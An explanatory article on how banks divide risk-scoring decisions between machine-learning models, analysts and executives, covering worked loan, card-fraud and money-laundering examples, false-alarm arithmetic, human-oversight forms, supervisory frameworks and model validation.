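# Dividing judgement between models, risk officers and executives in AI-based risk scoring

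## How a risk score becomes a decision

Risk scoring gives a loan application, payment or customer a number that estimates the chance of a bad outcome, such as default, fraud or attempted money laundering. Banks, insurers and payment firms have done this with statistical formulas for decades. Many now use machine learning, in which a program works out the formula from past cases whose outcomes the firm knows. Some have added language models that read documents and draft text.

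People still have to turn a risk score into a decision. Someone has to set the threshold, the score at which a case is treated differently, someone has to investigate the doubtful cases, and someone has to decide what happens to the applicant or the payment. A firm that treats these tasks as a single decision will struggle to identify afterwards who made which mistake.

Turning a risk score into a decision involves three kinds of judgement. *Finding a pattern* is noticing that a case resembles earlier ones that went badly. *Assessing it in context* is working out what the resemblance means for this case, given facts the model may not have. *Choosing a response* is deciding what to do, which depends on law, cost and the firm's appetite for risk as much as on the facts of the case. Models are good at finding patterns when they have plenty of past examples to learn from, but even a perfect estimate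 doesn't settle the other two judgements. For example, a bank that knows one in eleven applicants like this one will default still has to decide whether to lend.

Other writers divide the work into more stages. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes a compliance officer's job as a sequence: gathering information, interpreting it, setting priorities, choosing an action and monitoring what follows. Older models covered one of these stages. Gong expects AI agents, systems built on a language model that take several steps and use tools to complete a task, to cover more of them. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, separates retrieving, transforming, analysing, recommending and owning the decision, and ranks ownership as the hardest to automate. The evidence for that ranking is mostly that financial firms have not handed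 ownership over to AI, which regulation or caution could explain as well as any limit of the technology.

### A loan application

Suppose someone asks a bank for an £8,000 loan. The bank's model takes in their income, existing debts and repayment history. It may also use payment behaviour, cash flow and other information from outside the usual credit file. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, calls this extra information "alternative data" in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The model returns a 9% chance of default within a year. This bank approves applications below 5% and declines those above 15%. Scores in between form the review band, and a person looks at those cases.

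That person is the analyst, who finds that the score is high because the applicant's income halved for five months. The payslips show that the applicant was on parental leave and has received full salary since. The drop in income was real, but given the leave, it matters much less than the score implies. The next step is to choose a response. The bank could lend the full sum, lend £5,000, ask for more documents or decline, and two analysts who agree on every fact in the file could still choose differently.

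If the score had been 17%, the bank's policy would have indicated a refusal. An analyst with the authority to do so could still have approved the loan because of the payslips. That would have been an override, which is a person's decision to depart from what the score or policy indicates. An override can also be a refusal, as when a document check finds a forged payslip and an analyst rejects an applicant who scored 3%.

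Software has begun to supply some of the context as well. A Financial Stability Board case study describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses generative AI in lending to small and medium-sized businesses. The tool extracts figures from financial documents and drafts the credit narrative, and it cut the time to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with "over 80%" accuracy. That is useful for a first draft but could still leave nearly one item in five wrong, so the person approving the loan has to check the draft against the documents.

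### A card payment

At two in the morning, someone tries to spend £640 at an electronics shop in Lisbon with a card normally used for groceries in Leeds. The bank has a moment to approve or decline the payment. Its model compares the place, hour, amount and device with the cardholder's history and with past frauds, and estimates a 55% chance of fraud.

No analyst could open a file in that time, so the bank's system follows a rule that someone wrote earlier. It releases payments scored below 20%, refuses those above 80%, and holds the rest while it messages the cardholder's phone. Here, the cardholder is on holiday and supplies the context by tapping "yes, this was me". If no reply comes, the system raises an alert, which is a case flagged for someone to examine. A fraud analyst then looks at the recent payments, rings the customer, and unblocks or cancels the card.

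In payment fraud, people now mostly judge detection rules rather than individual payments. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that processes millions of payments a day and monitors more than 80 million signals. An AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and the bank's fraud analytics team approves every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. This before-and-after comparison at one bank cannot separate the agent's effect from changes in fraudsters' behaviour or the effect of the bank's other defences.

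### A customer flagged for money laundering

Money laundering disguises criminal proceeds as legitimate income, and signs of it emerge over weeks, if at all. In one hypothetical case, a café's monthly cash deposits rise from £9,000 to £31,000, and most of the money leaves for a foreign account within a day. The café also shares an address with two other companies that use the same bank. A monitoring model scores the café above the alert threshold.

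The analyst who picks up the alert has time to investigate, and needs it to find out whether the café has opened a second branch, who owns the other two companies, and whether a colleague closed a similar alert last year and why. Much of this information comes from company registers, old case notes and the customer's own answers rather than the transaction data. The Financial Stability Board reports that some medium and large firms now use generative AI to combine such sources and write up the investigation, which saves time and makes the reports more consistent.

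The bank responds in stages, and different people may be responsible for each. The analyst can close the alert with a written reason or pass it to the officer who decides whether to report a suspicion to the authorities. The bank decides separately whether to keep the café as a customer. A report of suspicion is not a finding of guilt, and the bank may never learn whether there was a crime.

In all three cases, the judgements are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Whoever set the threshold for automatic refusal at 15% chose the response for thousands of future cases without seeing any of them, even though each refusal may look like the model's decision. Context can also become part of the pattern, as the analyst's discovery would if the lender added parental leave to its model as a variable. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. New data may fix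 a bad pattern, but a harsh response to an accurate score requires a change of policy.

### Two kinds of error, and why most alerts are false

A scoring system can miss a bad case (a false negative) or flag a good one (a false positive). These errors harm different people. A missed fraud loses money for the bank or the cardholder, while flagging an honest payment embarrasses a customer at the till and wastes an analyst's time. For a given model, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each does.

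The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare bad cases are. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 2% of honest ones, then in 100,000 payments it flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest payments. Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, or 4.3%, are frauds, so an analyst working through them would review about 22 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

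In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are bad, *d* the share of bad cases the model flags and *f* the share of good cases it flags, then the share of alerts that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same model, with *d* at 90% and *f* at 2%, gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Share of cases that are bad | Bad cases caught, per 100,000 | Bad cases missed | Good cases flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
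|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

A lender with a 5% default rate among its applicants is in the top row, and its analysts can treat a flag as fairly strong evidence. A flag is weaker evidence for a fraud team in the bottom row, even though its model is equally good. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The model in the bottom row classifies 98% of payments correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.9% of them.

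Better models help. The Financial Stability Board notes that authorities have seen both kinds of error fall where firms use AI against fraud and financial crime. But the model in the example would still need to raise far fewer false alarms. It flags one honest payment in 50. By the formula, for half the alerts in the bottom row to be true while the model still catches 90% of frauds, it could flag at most one honest payment in 1,110.

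The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about reported successes. Another bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies uses machine learning to warn of trouble among its small-business borrowers. In 2022 the model flagged over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty repaying, and over 80% of the at-risk borrowers it flagged avoided default. The first figure is *d*, but the case study doesn't give *f*, the share of healthy borrowers who were also flagged. Without *f*, the second figure is hard to interpret, because healthy businesses flagged by mistake would also avoid default and be counted as successes.

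Firms often cannot observe all of their errors. A bank that declines an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, and a money launderer who sets off no alert does not appear in the statistics.

### The three lines, and what "risk officer" means

Financial firms usually divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors endorses. In the first line, the managers who run an operation own its risks and control them directly. The second line is the risk function, compliance and similar departments, which set risk policy, monitor how the business applies it and challenge the business when they disagree. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance that the other two are doing their jobs, for instance by sampling overrides and checking whether each has a recorded reason.

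The IIA's *Important update Three Lines Model* places the first and second lines within management, overseen by the board, and keeps internal audit separate from both. The risk function is therefore independent of the people who earn the revenue, but its head is still one of the firm's executives.

Analysts usually sit in the first line. The analyst who reads the payslips works in the lending operation, and the one who rings the cardholder works in the payments operation. Practice varies more for money laundering, where some firms put the investigators in business operations and others put them in compliance. The accountable executive is the named senior manager who answers to the regulator for a system or activity. For a lending system this is typically the head of the lending business, in the first line, while a chief risk officer answers for the risk function. Both see a handful of individual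 cases at most, but they answer for the thresholds, the number of analysts, and how much authority each analyst has.

The title "risk officer" is ambiguous. It can mean an analyst, who might clear 60 files a day, or a member of the risk function, who might spend a month arguing that the review band is too narrow and clear no files at all. A policy that says "a risk officer reviews the model's output" could describe either job, and a firm can have one without the other. If the same person does both, nobody is left to challenge how they decide cases.

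### How widely firms use AI for this

Surveys show that AI use is common but are much less clear about how much the systems decide. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level. The most common risk and compliance uses were fraud detection (58% of firms) and credit risk modelling (54%), though these figures appear to include pilots. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which ran the survey, collected answers from 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. Smaller firms made up a relatively large part of the sample. Participation was voluntary and firms keen on AI were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are best treated as high estimates.

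The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, says 86% use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that act broadly on their own. No more than 9% expected to let agents initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, including firms with plans to do so in the coming year.

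Those low figures cover only agents, so they don't show that people make nearly all the decisions. The previous British survey, from 2024, asked about AI uses of every kind. Sisodia reports that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. (The 2% in the newer survey is a share of firms, not uses.) A bank can truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents even if it uses an ordinary scoring model and two thresholds to decide most of its loan applications before any analyst opens a file.

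## Deciding what the model may settle alone

Before dividing the work, a firm has to list every decision in the pipeline, including the ones its staff don't think of as decisions. A lender's managers will readily name approving and refusing loans, but they may forget the choice of data the model sees, the threshold for automatic refusal, the rule that drops an application after 30 days without payslips, and the choice to keep the model running after its errors rise. The firm then assigns each decision to the model, an analyst or an executive. The resulting statement of decision rights sets out who or what may take each kind of decision, and who may stop it.

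The items need to be narrow. "Decide the loan" contains at least two decisions, because a wrong approval can cost the bank £8,000 and a wrong refusal denies the applicant a loan they would have repaid. A bank might let its model approve loans alone but require a person to agree to any refusal. In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms record who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, and that people who did not build the system monitor it once it is live.

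### What pushes a decision towards a person

Six criteria do most of the sorting: the consequence of an error, reversibility, volume, speed, explainability and the authority that passes to the system.

The consequences of a decision depend on who is harmed as well as how badly. Refusing a card payment inconveniences one customer, while closing a café's account could stop it paying its staff. A decision that matters little in any single case can also affect many people. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year and 3% of them have risk scores between 12% and 15%. Lowering the refusal threshold from 15% to 12% would turn away up to 1,500 more people a year without anyone reviewing their applications. Executives should therefore set thresholds, even when the individual loans are modest.

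An error can be reversed only if someone notices it. A cardholder notices a refused payment at once and can correct it by tapping a button. Nobody complains about a money-laundering alert that an analyst closes by mistake, since the customer either doesn't know about it or benefits from it. That error may be permanent, even though the bank can reopen the alert at any time.

High volume and the need for speed are separate reasons to let the model decide. If an analyst needed five minutes per payment, checking 100,000 payments a day would take more than 1,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 2,088 alerts in the earlier example would take 22 analysts. A bank can handle high volume by hiring more analysts or flagging fewer cases, but neither helps when a decision has to be instant.

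Explainability matters because reviewers need to see the reasons for a score to check it. An analyst who sees only "17%" cannot tell that five months of low income produced the score, so has no reason to ask about parental leave. The Financial Stability Board advises firms to choose a more explainable system where feasible, or to consider compensating controls. Human approval is a weak control if the approver can't see the reasons for the score.

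The last criterion is what the system may do with its output. It might only display a score, or it might recommend a refusal, hold a payment or send money. Each of these leaves a person less time to catch a mistake than the one before.

The criteria often conflict. Card payments must be decided too quickly for a person to review them, even where the consequence of an error calls for review. Often the best solution is to change the decision itself rather than who makes it. The bank in the earlier example lets its model hold a doubtful payment, which is easy to undo, and leaves cancelling the card to an analyst. Even a hold can cause problems, because a customer who has to wait an hour for an answer will probably leave the shop.

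### How American bank examiners are told to look at it

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title is the US government's new name for AI, which an executive order introduced that autumn. The term covers what American law already called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes bank systems that are no more intelligent than the staff who use them.

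The new framework is narrower in practice than its name suggests. The OCC says its existing principles on model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model, apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic. The new framework is therefore more relevant to a tool that drafts credit memos or an agent that investigates alerts than to a conventional default model.

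The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. An error in a draft memo does no harm until someone relies on it. But if the agent can pay refunds of up to £500 and a faulty rule sends out 2,000 of them overnight, the bank could lose up to £1 million by morning.

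The comparison holds only while the drafting tool stays limited. If a lender's staff approve loans based on an AI-written credit narrative, an error in the draft can become an error in the decision. A firm therefore has to consider how people use a tool's output as well as what the tool can do by itself.

The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for placing each use of AI in a risk tier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors that could affect the tier. These include the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, autonomy, explainability, the sensitivity of the data and the permissions the system holds. The bank considers volume later, when it decides how closely people should be involved.

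The OCC says that a risk classification may take account of the degree of human oversight, but a bank also chooses its oversight based on the classification. This circularity could mislead a bank that adds a reviewer who approves everything, moves the system to a lower tier and then uses that tier to justify light controls. A bank can avoid this by first rating the risk as if there were no human oversight, then choosing the oversight.

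Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and should adjust their work to the bank's size and the importance of each use. Still, Morrison Foerster notes that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider. A bank is free to use other tiers, but it would be wise to prepare to explain to an examiner why it lets software move money.

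### Six forms of human oversight

Once a firm knows how much human involvement a decision needs, it has to choose what the person will do. The tenth sound practice in the Financial Stability Board's June draft describes six common forms of oversight.

The strictest form is human-in-the-loop, in which a person approves each output before it takes effect. The draft suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. The approver can catch an error before it harms anyone. However, this is the most expensive form because the cost rises with every case, and a tired approver may stop checking.

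In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person monitors the system and can intervene, but does not approve each output. The draft's example is a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts a member of staff when a customer seems frustrated. This arrangement suits large volumes because people spend their time where they are most likely to help. It works less well when the system gives a wrong output with high confidence, because the system will not flag that case.

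The OCC and the Financial Stability Board define "human-on-the-loop" differently. The board's draft includes people who intervene "periodically or only where necessary". According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's version generally means active monitoring, with the authority and practical ability to intervene. A team that reads a sample of loan refusals once a month could meet the board's definition but would struggle to meet the OCC's, so a policy that only says "human-on-the-loop" doesn't specify how actively people must monitor the model.

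AI-in-the-loop means using AI to monitor a firm's AI systems and raise alerts, while people decide how to respond. According to the draft, this may become necessary as firms run more AI systems. A bank with 200 models would struggle to read each one's results every morning. But the monitoring software can fail too, and it may miss the same errors as the model it monitors if both were trained on the same data.

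Under human-in-command, people work at a higher level, deciding how much autonomy a system has, setting its limits and managing its overall impact. The draft recommends it for highly autonomous AI, but it also suits an ordinary scoring model. An analyst who thinks the refusal threshold is too harsh can only overturn refusals one at a time, whereas an executive can change the threshold. The executive, however, will not learn about individual circumstances, such as an applicant having been on parental leave.

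A kill switch lets people halt or restrict a system. The draft includes complete shutdown, which firms can use in algorithmic trading, and a gradual handover from automatic to human operation. A firm can use a kill switch to limit the damage before it understands the cause, but it also needs a fallback. If a bank switches off its fraud model on a day when 100 of its 100,000 payments are fraudulent, releasing every payment lets all the frauds through, while stopping every payment blocks 99,900 legitimate ones. A cruder set of rules, kept ready and tested, would usually be better than either option.

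Contestability lets customers appeal decisions, such as a loan refusal they suspect was biased. Customers often know facts that the bank lacks, and an appeal can reveal a wrong refusal. But some people don't appeal because they don't know they can or don't have the time. Appeals are also little help with money-laundering alerts, which customers seldom hear about.

These forms address different failures, so most pipelines need several. For automatic loan refusals, a bank could have an executive set the threshold, let applicants appeal to an analyst and keep a switch that sends every application to staff. The Financial Stability Board adds that oversight is meaningful only if the people doing it have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form to another, such as a fall in a system's performance.

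The board published its final version on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), human oversight is still the tenth of 12 voluntary practices, and the board made revisions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the board now calls for more intensive oversight of agents in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Neither article mentions a change to the six forms.

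The board also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This correction is helpful for a statement of decision rights, which can list an agent as making a decision but still needs to name a person accountable for that decision.

### Can a formula do the sorting?

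Two managers could apply the same criteria and reach different answers, so a formula has some appeal. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a formula for deciding whether to automate a role. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but their protocol is not the bank's official policy.

The protocol applies five tests in order. The first requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four each score a risk from 0 to 1: losing unwritten know-how, becoming less able to cope with failures, regulatory exposure, and losing the trust of customers or staff. The assessment stops at the first risk that scores 0.70 or more.

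If a role fails the test for benefit, know-how or resilience, the firm keeps the human role. If it fails on regulation, AI carries out the work and a person supervises. If it fails on trust, AI assists and a person decides. For a role that passes all five tests, the firm calculates a weighted average of the four risks, with weights of 30%, 25%, 30% and 15%. A person supervises if the result is 0.60 or above, and the firm can automate the role if it is lower.

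Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply this protocol to four stylised internal roles. Automation would save 50% in each role, so a test of cost alone would automate all four. Under the protocol, the firm automates invoice entry, keeps people in charge of responding to system failures and reviewing software architecture, and uses AI to assist people who coach managers.

The results are plausible, but the numbers behind them have little support. Staff at the lab agreed the weights and cut-offs in early 2026 and did not fit them to outcomes. A study of past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. The paper acknowledges both points. It also says the 0.60 cut-off was calibrated against the four examples, but only invoice entry reaches the combined check, where it scores 0.10, so any cut-off above 0.10 would have given the same four answers.

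None of the examples involves outside customers or a legal requirement for human oversight, so they do not test the regulatory score, which matters most in lending. The formula for that score is

0.4*C* + 0.4*J* + 0.2*R*.

*C* measures the consequences for customers and depends heavily on whether the decision concerns credit. *J* combines the number of audit bodies, past sanctions, the country and whether the law requires a person. *R* is the cost of restoring human oversight, as a share of €500,000. The first row of the table below is the paper's own example. The other two apply its formula to hypothetical cases with the same three audit bodies, past sanctions, sensitive data and €200,000 reversal cost.

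| Decision | *C* | *J* | *R* | Score | Result at the 0.70 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British loan approval, law requires a person | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.85 | A person supervises |
| Spanish loan approval, no such requirement | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.702 | A person supervises |
| Spanish account closure, law requires a person | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.66 | Passes |

The formula calls for a person in a Spanish loan decision, although the law does not require one. It lets an account closure through without a person, although the law in this hypothetical case reserves that decision for one. The combined check would catch the closure only if the other three risks averaged about 0.58 or more. Otherwise the protocol would recommend automating the decision fully.

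A small change in the weights reverses the result. With weights of 0.3 for *C* and 0.5 for *J*, the account closure scores 0.71 and fails. The protocol includes a forecast in which regulatory exposure rises by 0.05 a year, which would send the closure back for review after a year, but the reference software doesn't yet include that forecast. Even with it, a year would be too long to break the law.

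The underlying mistake is to treat a legal requirement as one factor in an average. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call such a requirement "a hard regulatory constraint, not a soft signal", yet in the Spanish case it adds only 0.18 to the score. A firm that wants to use the protocol should check the law first and score only the decisions the law leaves open. It should also change what happens after a failed regulatory test, because supervised AI may not be enough if the law requires a person to approve each case.

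The idea of "automation debt" is more useful. A firm can find that every step in a process is safe to automate and still end up with nobody who could notice or repair a failure. The protocol measures the share of a process's working time spent on automated steps and issues a warning at 80%. In the paper's example, a lender automates all five steps of making a loan, from scanning documents to generating the offer, and triggers the warning even though each step passed its own tests. A human check cancels the warning only if a regulator requires it. This restriction is hard to defend, because a voluntary check by a competent analyst could catch the same failure.

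### Decision rights in the three examples

The table below applies the sorting criteria to the loan, the card payment and the café. It is one reasonable division, and a firm with different products or staff could choose another. Legal limits on automated decisions may also require a person to be involved in some decisions assigned here to the model.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can override it | Who can stop the system |
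|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: approve below 5% | Model | Analyst, before the bank pays out | Head of lending or chief risk officer |
| Loan: decide from 5% to 15% | Analyst | Senior analyst | Head of lending or chief risk officer |
| Loan: refuse above 15% | Model | Analyst with override authority, including on appeal | Head of lending or chief risk officer |
| Loan: set the two thresholds | Head of lending | Chief risk officer, who can veto looser thresholds | Head of lending or chief risk officer |
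| Payment: release below 20% | Model | Fraud analyst, who can block later payments | Fraud duty manager, at any hour |
| Payment: hold from 20% to 80% | Model | Cardholder by confirming, or fraud analyst | Fraud duty manager, at any hour |
| Payment: refuse above 80% | Model | Fraud analyst, after speaking to the cardholder | Fraud duty manager, at any hour |
| Payment: unblock or cancel the card | Fraud analyst | Fraud duty manager | Fraud duty manager, at any hour |
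| Payment: set thresholds and approve new detection rules | Head of payments for thresholds, fraud analytics team for rules | Chief risk officer | Fraud duty manager, who can switch off a single rule |
| Café: raise an alert | Model | Nobody before an analyst has looked | Head of financial crime compliance, once a fallback is running |
| Café: close the alert | Analyst, with a written reason | Senior investigator, who can reopen it | Head of financial crime compliance, once a fallback is running |
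| Café: report a suspicion | Reporting officer | Nobody in the business that earns money from the customer | Head of financial crime compliance, once a fallback is running |
| Café: keep or close the account | Head of business banking, with advice from compliance | Senior executive, on the customer's appeal | Head of financial crime compliance, once a fallback is running |

Different levels of management have the authority to stop different systems because faults do damage at different speeds. A faulty fraud rule can block thousands of honest customers overnight, so the duty manager must be able to stop it without waiting for an executive. A faulty lending model does damage over days or weeks, which leaves time for a senior manager to review the evidence. Some monitoring for money laundering must continue throughout, so whoever stops that system must first have a replacement.

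Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it. The head of lending loses business every day the model is off and so has a reason to switch it back on early. The bank could therefore require the chief risk officer to agree to the restart as well.

Using the right to stop the model also depends on having enough analysts to review applications without it. Suppose a lender receives 400 applications a day, 80 of them fall in the review band, and an analyst clears 60 applications a day. Two analysts are enough while the model is running. If someone stops it, the lender needs seven, and with only two, 280 applications go unanswered on the first day.

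## Checking the model that finds the patterns

If a bank lets its model approve every loan scored below 5%, nobody reads those applications. The bank depends on the scores being right, meaning that about 4% of applicants scored at 4% default. Banks check this before launch and for as long as the model is in use, as part of what supervisors call model risk management.

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a separate 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The loan model and the model that flagged the café would now come under the same guidance.

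*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), defines the jobs more precisely. An owner coordinates the model's development and upkeep, a developer builds it, a reviewer checks it, and an approver, often a committee, decides whether the firm may use it. Both regulators let the firm decide who holds most other powers of refusal, so the last column below shows one workable arrangement for the lending model.

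| Stage | Who does the work | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Model owner, in the lending business | Risk function |
| Data checks | Developers, with the staff who run the source systems | Validators |
| Development testing | Developers, with some of the analysts who will use the score | Model owner |
| Validation | Validators, who did not build the model | Validators, who can block the launch until the committee rules |
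| Approval | Model risk committee | Model risk committee |
| Monitoring | Model owner, with validators reviewing the results | Head of lending or chief risk officer, who can stop the model |
| Correction or retirement | Developers make the change and validators check it | Model risk committee |

### Before the model goes live

The owner starts by writing down what the score is for, such as estimating the chance that a new applicant for a personal loan of up to £15,000 will default within a year. These limits matter because, as the American agencies point out, even an accurate model carries high risk if people misuse it. Suppose the bank's marketing team uses the loan score to decide which existing customers should get a higher credit limit. The model was trained on people who had applied for loans, and customers who haven't applied may behave differently. The agencies advise banks that extend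 a model to a new use to review the existing controls and consider further analysis.

OSFI expects development data to be accurate, representative of the people the model will score, lawful to use, traceable to its source and up to date. Firms should also check regularly for outliers, missing values and inconsistencies. If a payroll feed records a month with no data as a month with no pay, the model will treat the supplier's error as a drop in income. If thousands of past records contain the same error, the model will also give too little weight to real drops in income.

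Developers then test whether the model works on cases it has not seen. In out-of-sample testing, they hold back some loans and compare the model's predictions with how those loans turned out. In out-of-time testing, they use loans from a later period, such as testing a model built on loans from 2022 to 2024 on loans from 2025. This is usually the harder test, because prices, wages and the mix of applicants will have changed. The American agencies allow developers to run these tests themselves, with help from the model's users, so good test results do not replace validation.

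The agencies want "effective challenge" throughout the model's life, meaning critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A statistician who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

Validators check whether the model's design makes sense, which the agencies call conceptual soundness. For a traditional credit formula, they can ask whether each variable is plausibly connected with default. That is harder with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables. The agencies suggest using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to the score, or comparing the model with another one. A validator might build a simple formula from income, debt, repayment history and length of employment. If the complicated model predicts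 defaults only slightly better, the developers should have to explain why the bank needs it.

The amount of this work a model needs depends on its materiality, which the agencies define by exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business. A model that approves 10,000 loans of £8,000 controls £80 million of lending, so its exposure alone makes it material. The money-laundering model controls no portfolio, but its purpose makes it material because it helps the bank meet a legal duty. A bank may decide that a model forecasting queues in its branches is immaterial. It could then just keep the model on a list, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

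Banks should also consider their models together. If the loan model and the fraud model use the same income data, one fault in that data could affect both on the same day. Teams validating the models separately might miss this, because each team would treat the shared data as somebody else's responsibility.

After validation, the approver decides whether to approve the model. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them, or if the people involved with the model justify using it anyway. The second route is risky because a lending team will nearly always have a justification for a model that increases lending, so a committee would do well to ask for a compensating control too.

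The American agencies also accept that a bank may sometimes need a model before validation is complete. Suppose fraudsters find a way around the card model on a Friday, and the developers have a replacement by the evening. The bank could use the replacement over the weekend if it tells the fraud team about the known weaknesses, checks the results every hour and lets the new model hold payments but not refuse them. The agencies set no time limit on such exceptions, so the approver should set one. Otherwise, the model could still be running unvalidated months later.

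Banks buy many of their models, and a vendor may refuse to disclose the code, data or method. The agencies still regard validation as important and advise banks to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. A bank can learn a lot without the code, for example by running the model on 20,000 of its own old loans and comparing the scores with the outcomes. It should also document and justify any customisation. Later updates by the vendor may make last year's validation out of date. OSFI lists version updates among the changes that firms should track, and a bank's contract can require the vendor to give notice of them.

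### When 300 loans default instead of 200

Suppose the bank's model approved 10,000 loans last year, all with a predicted default probability below 5% and averaging 2%. The model therefore predicted 200 defaults, but a year later 300 borrowers have defaulted. Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, should establish whether chance could explain the gap.

If *n* loans default independently, each with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of defaults, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is

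√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

The 100 extra defaults are about seven standard deviations above expectation, so chance alone can't credibly explain them. A bank with an alarm set at three standard deviations would have investigated once defaults passed 242.

Loans do not default independently, because a recession or a factory closure affects many borrowers at once. Suppose the underlying default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The number of defaults then has a standard deviation of about 52, so 300 defaults is just under two standard deviations above the expected number. A bad year could therefore explain the result even if the model is sound on average. The bank has still made riskier loans than it intended, but rebuilding the model might be the wrong response.

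The error also changes what the 5% approval cut-off means. If defaults are 1.5 times the prediction at every score, an applicant scored 5% really has a 7.5% chance of default. The model is therefore approving some applicants whom the bank's lending policy would send to an analyst. To approve only applicants whose real chance of default is below 5%, the bank would have to lower the cut-off to about 3.3%.

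The total doesn't show whether the error is the same at every score. The table gives two ways the same 300 defaults could arise.

| Score | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults if the error is even | Actual defaults if the error is all in the top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 3,200 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 1–2% | 2,400 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2–3% | 2,400 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 3–5% | 2,000 | 80 | 120 | 180 |
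| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

If the error is spread evenly across the bands, the model still ranks applicants correctly, and the bank can recalibrate it by multiplying every score by 1.5. If the error is all in the top band, the same correction would make the scores of 8,000 correctly scored borrowers too high. It would also predict only 120 defaults in the top band, where 180 occurred. The bank would need to find out what is different about the borrowers in that band. They may have come through a new broker who exaggerated their incomes, in which case the bank should deal with the broker before changing the model.

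The model owner's team should detect the problem, because it runs the monitoring. It doesn't need to wait a year. If defaults arrived evenly, there would be about 75 after three months instead of the expected 50, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations assuming defaults are independent. Defaults on new loans often take longer to appear, so the team should also track missed payments.

The developers then diagnose the cause. They can check whether the data have changed, whether the bank is lending to different people, and whether defaults have risen at other lenders too. Analysts can help by reading a sample of the failed loans. The validators should check the diagnosis themselves, because developers have a reason to blame the economy rather than their own model.

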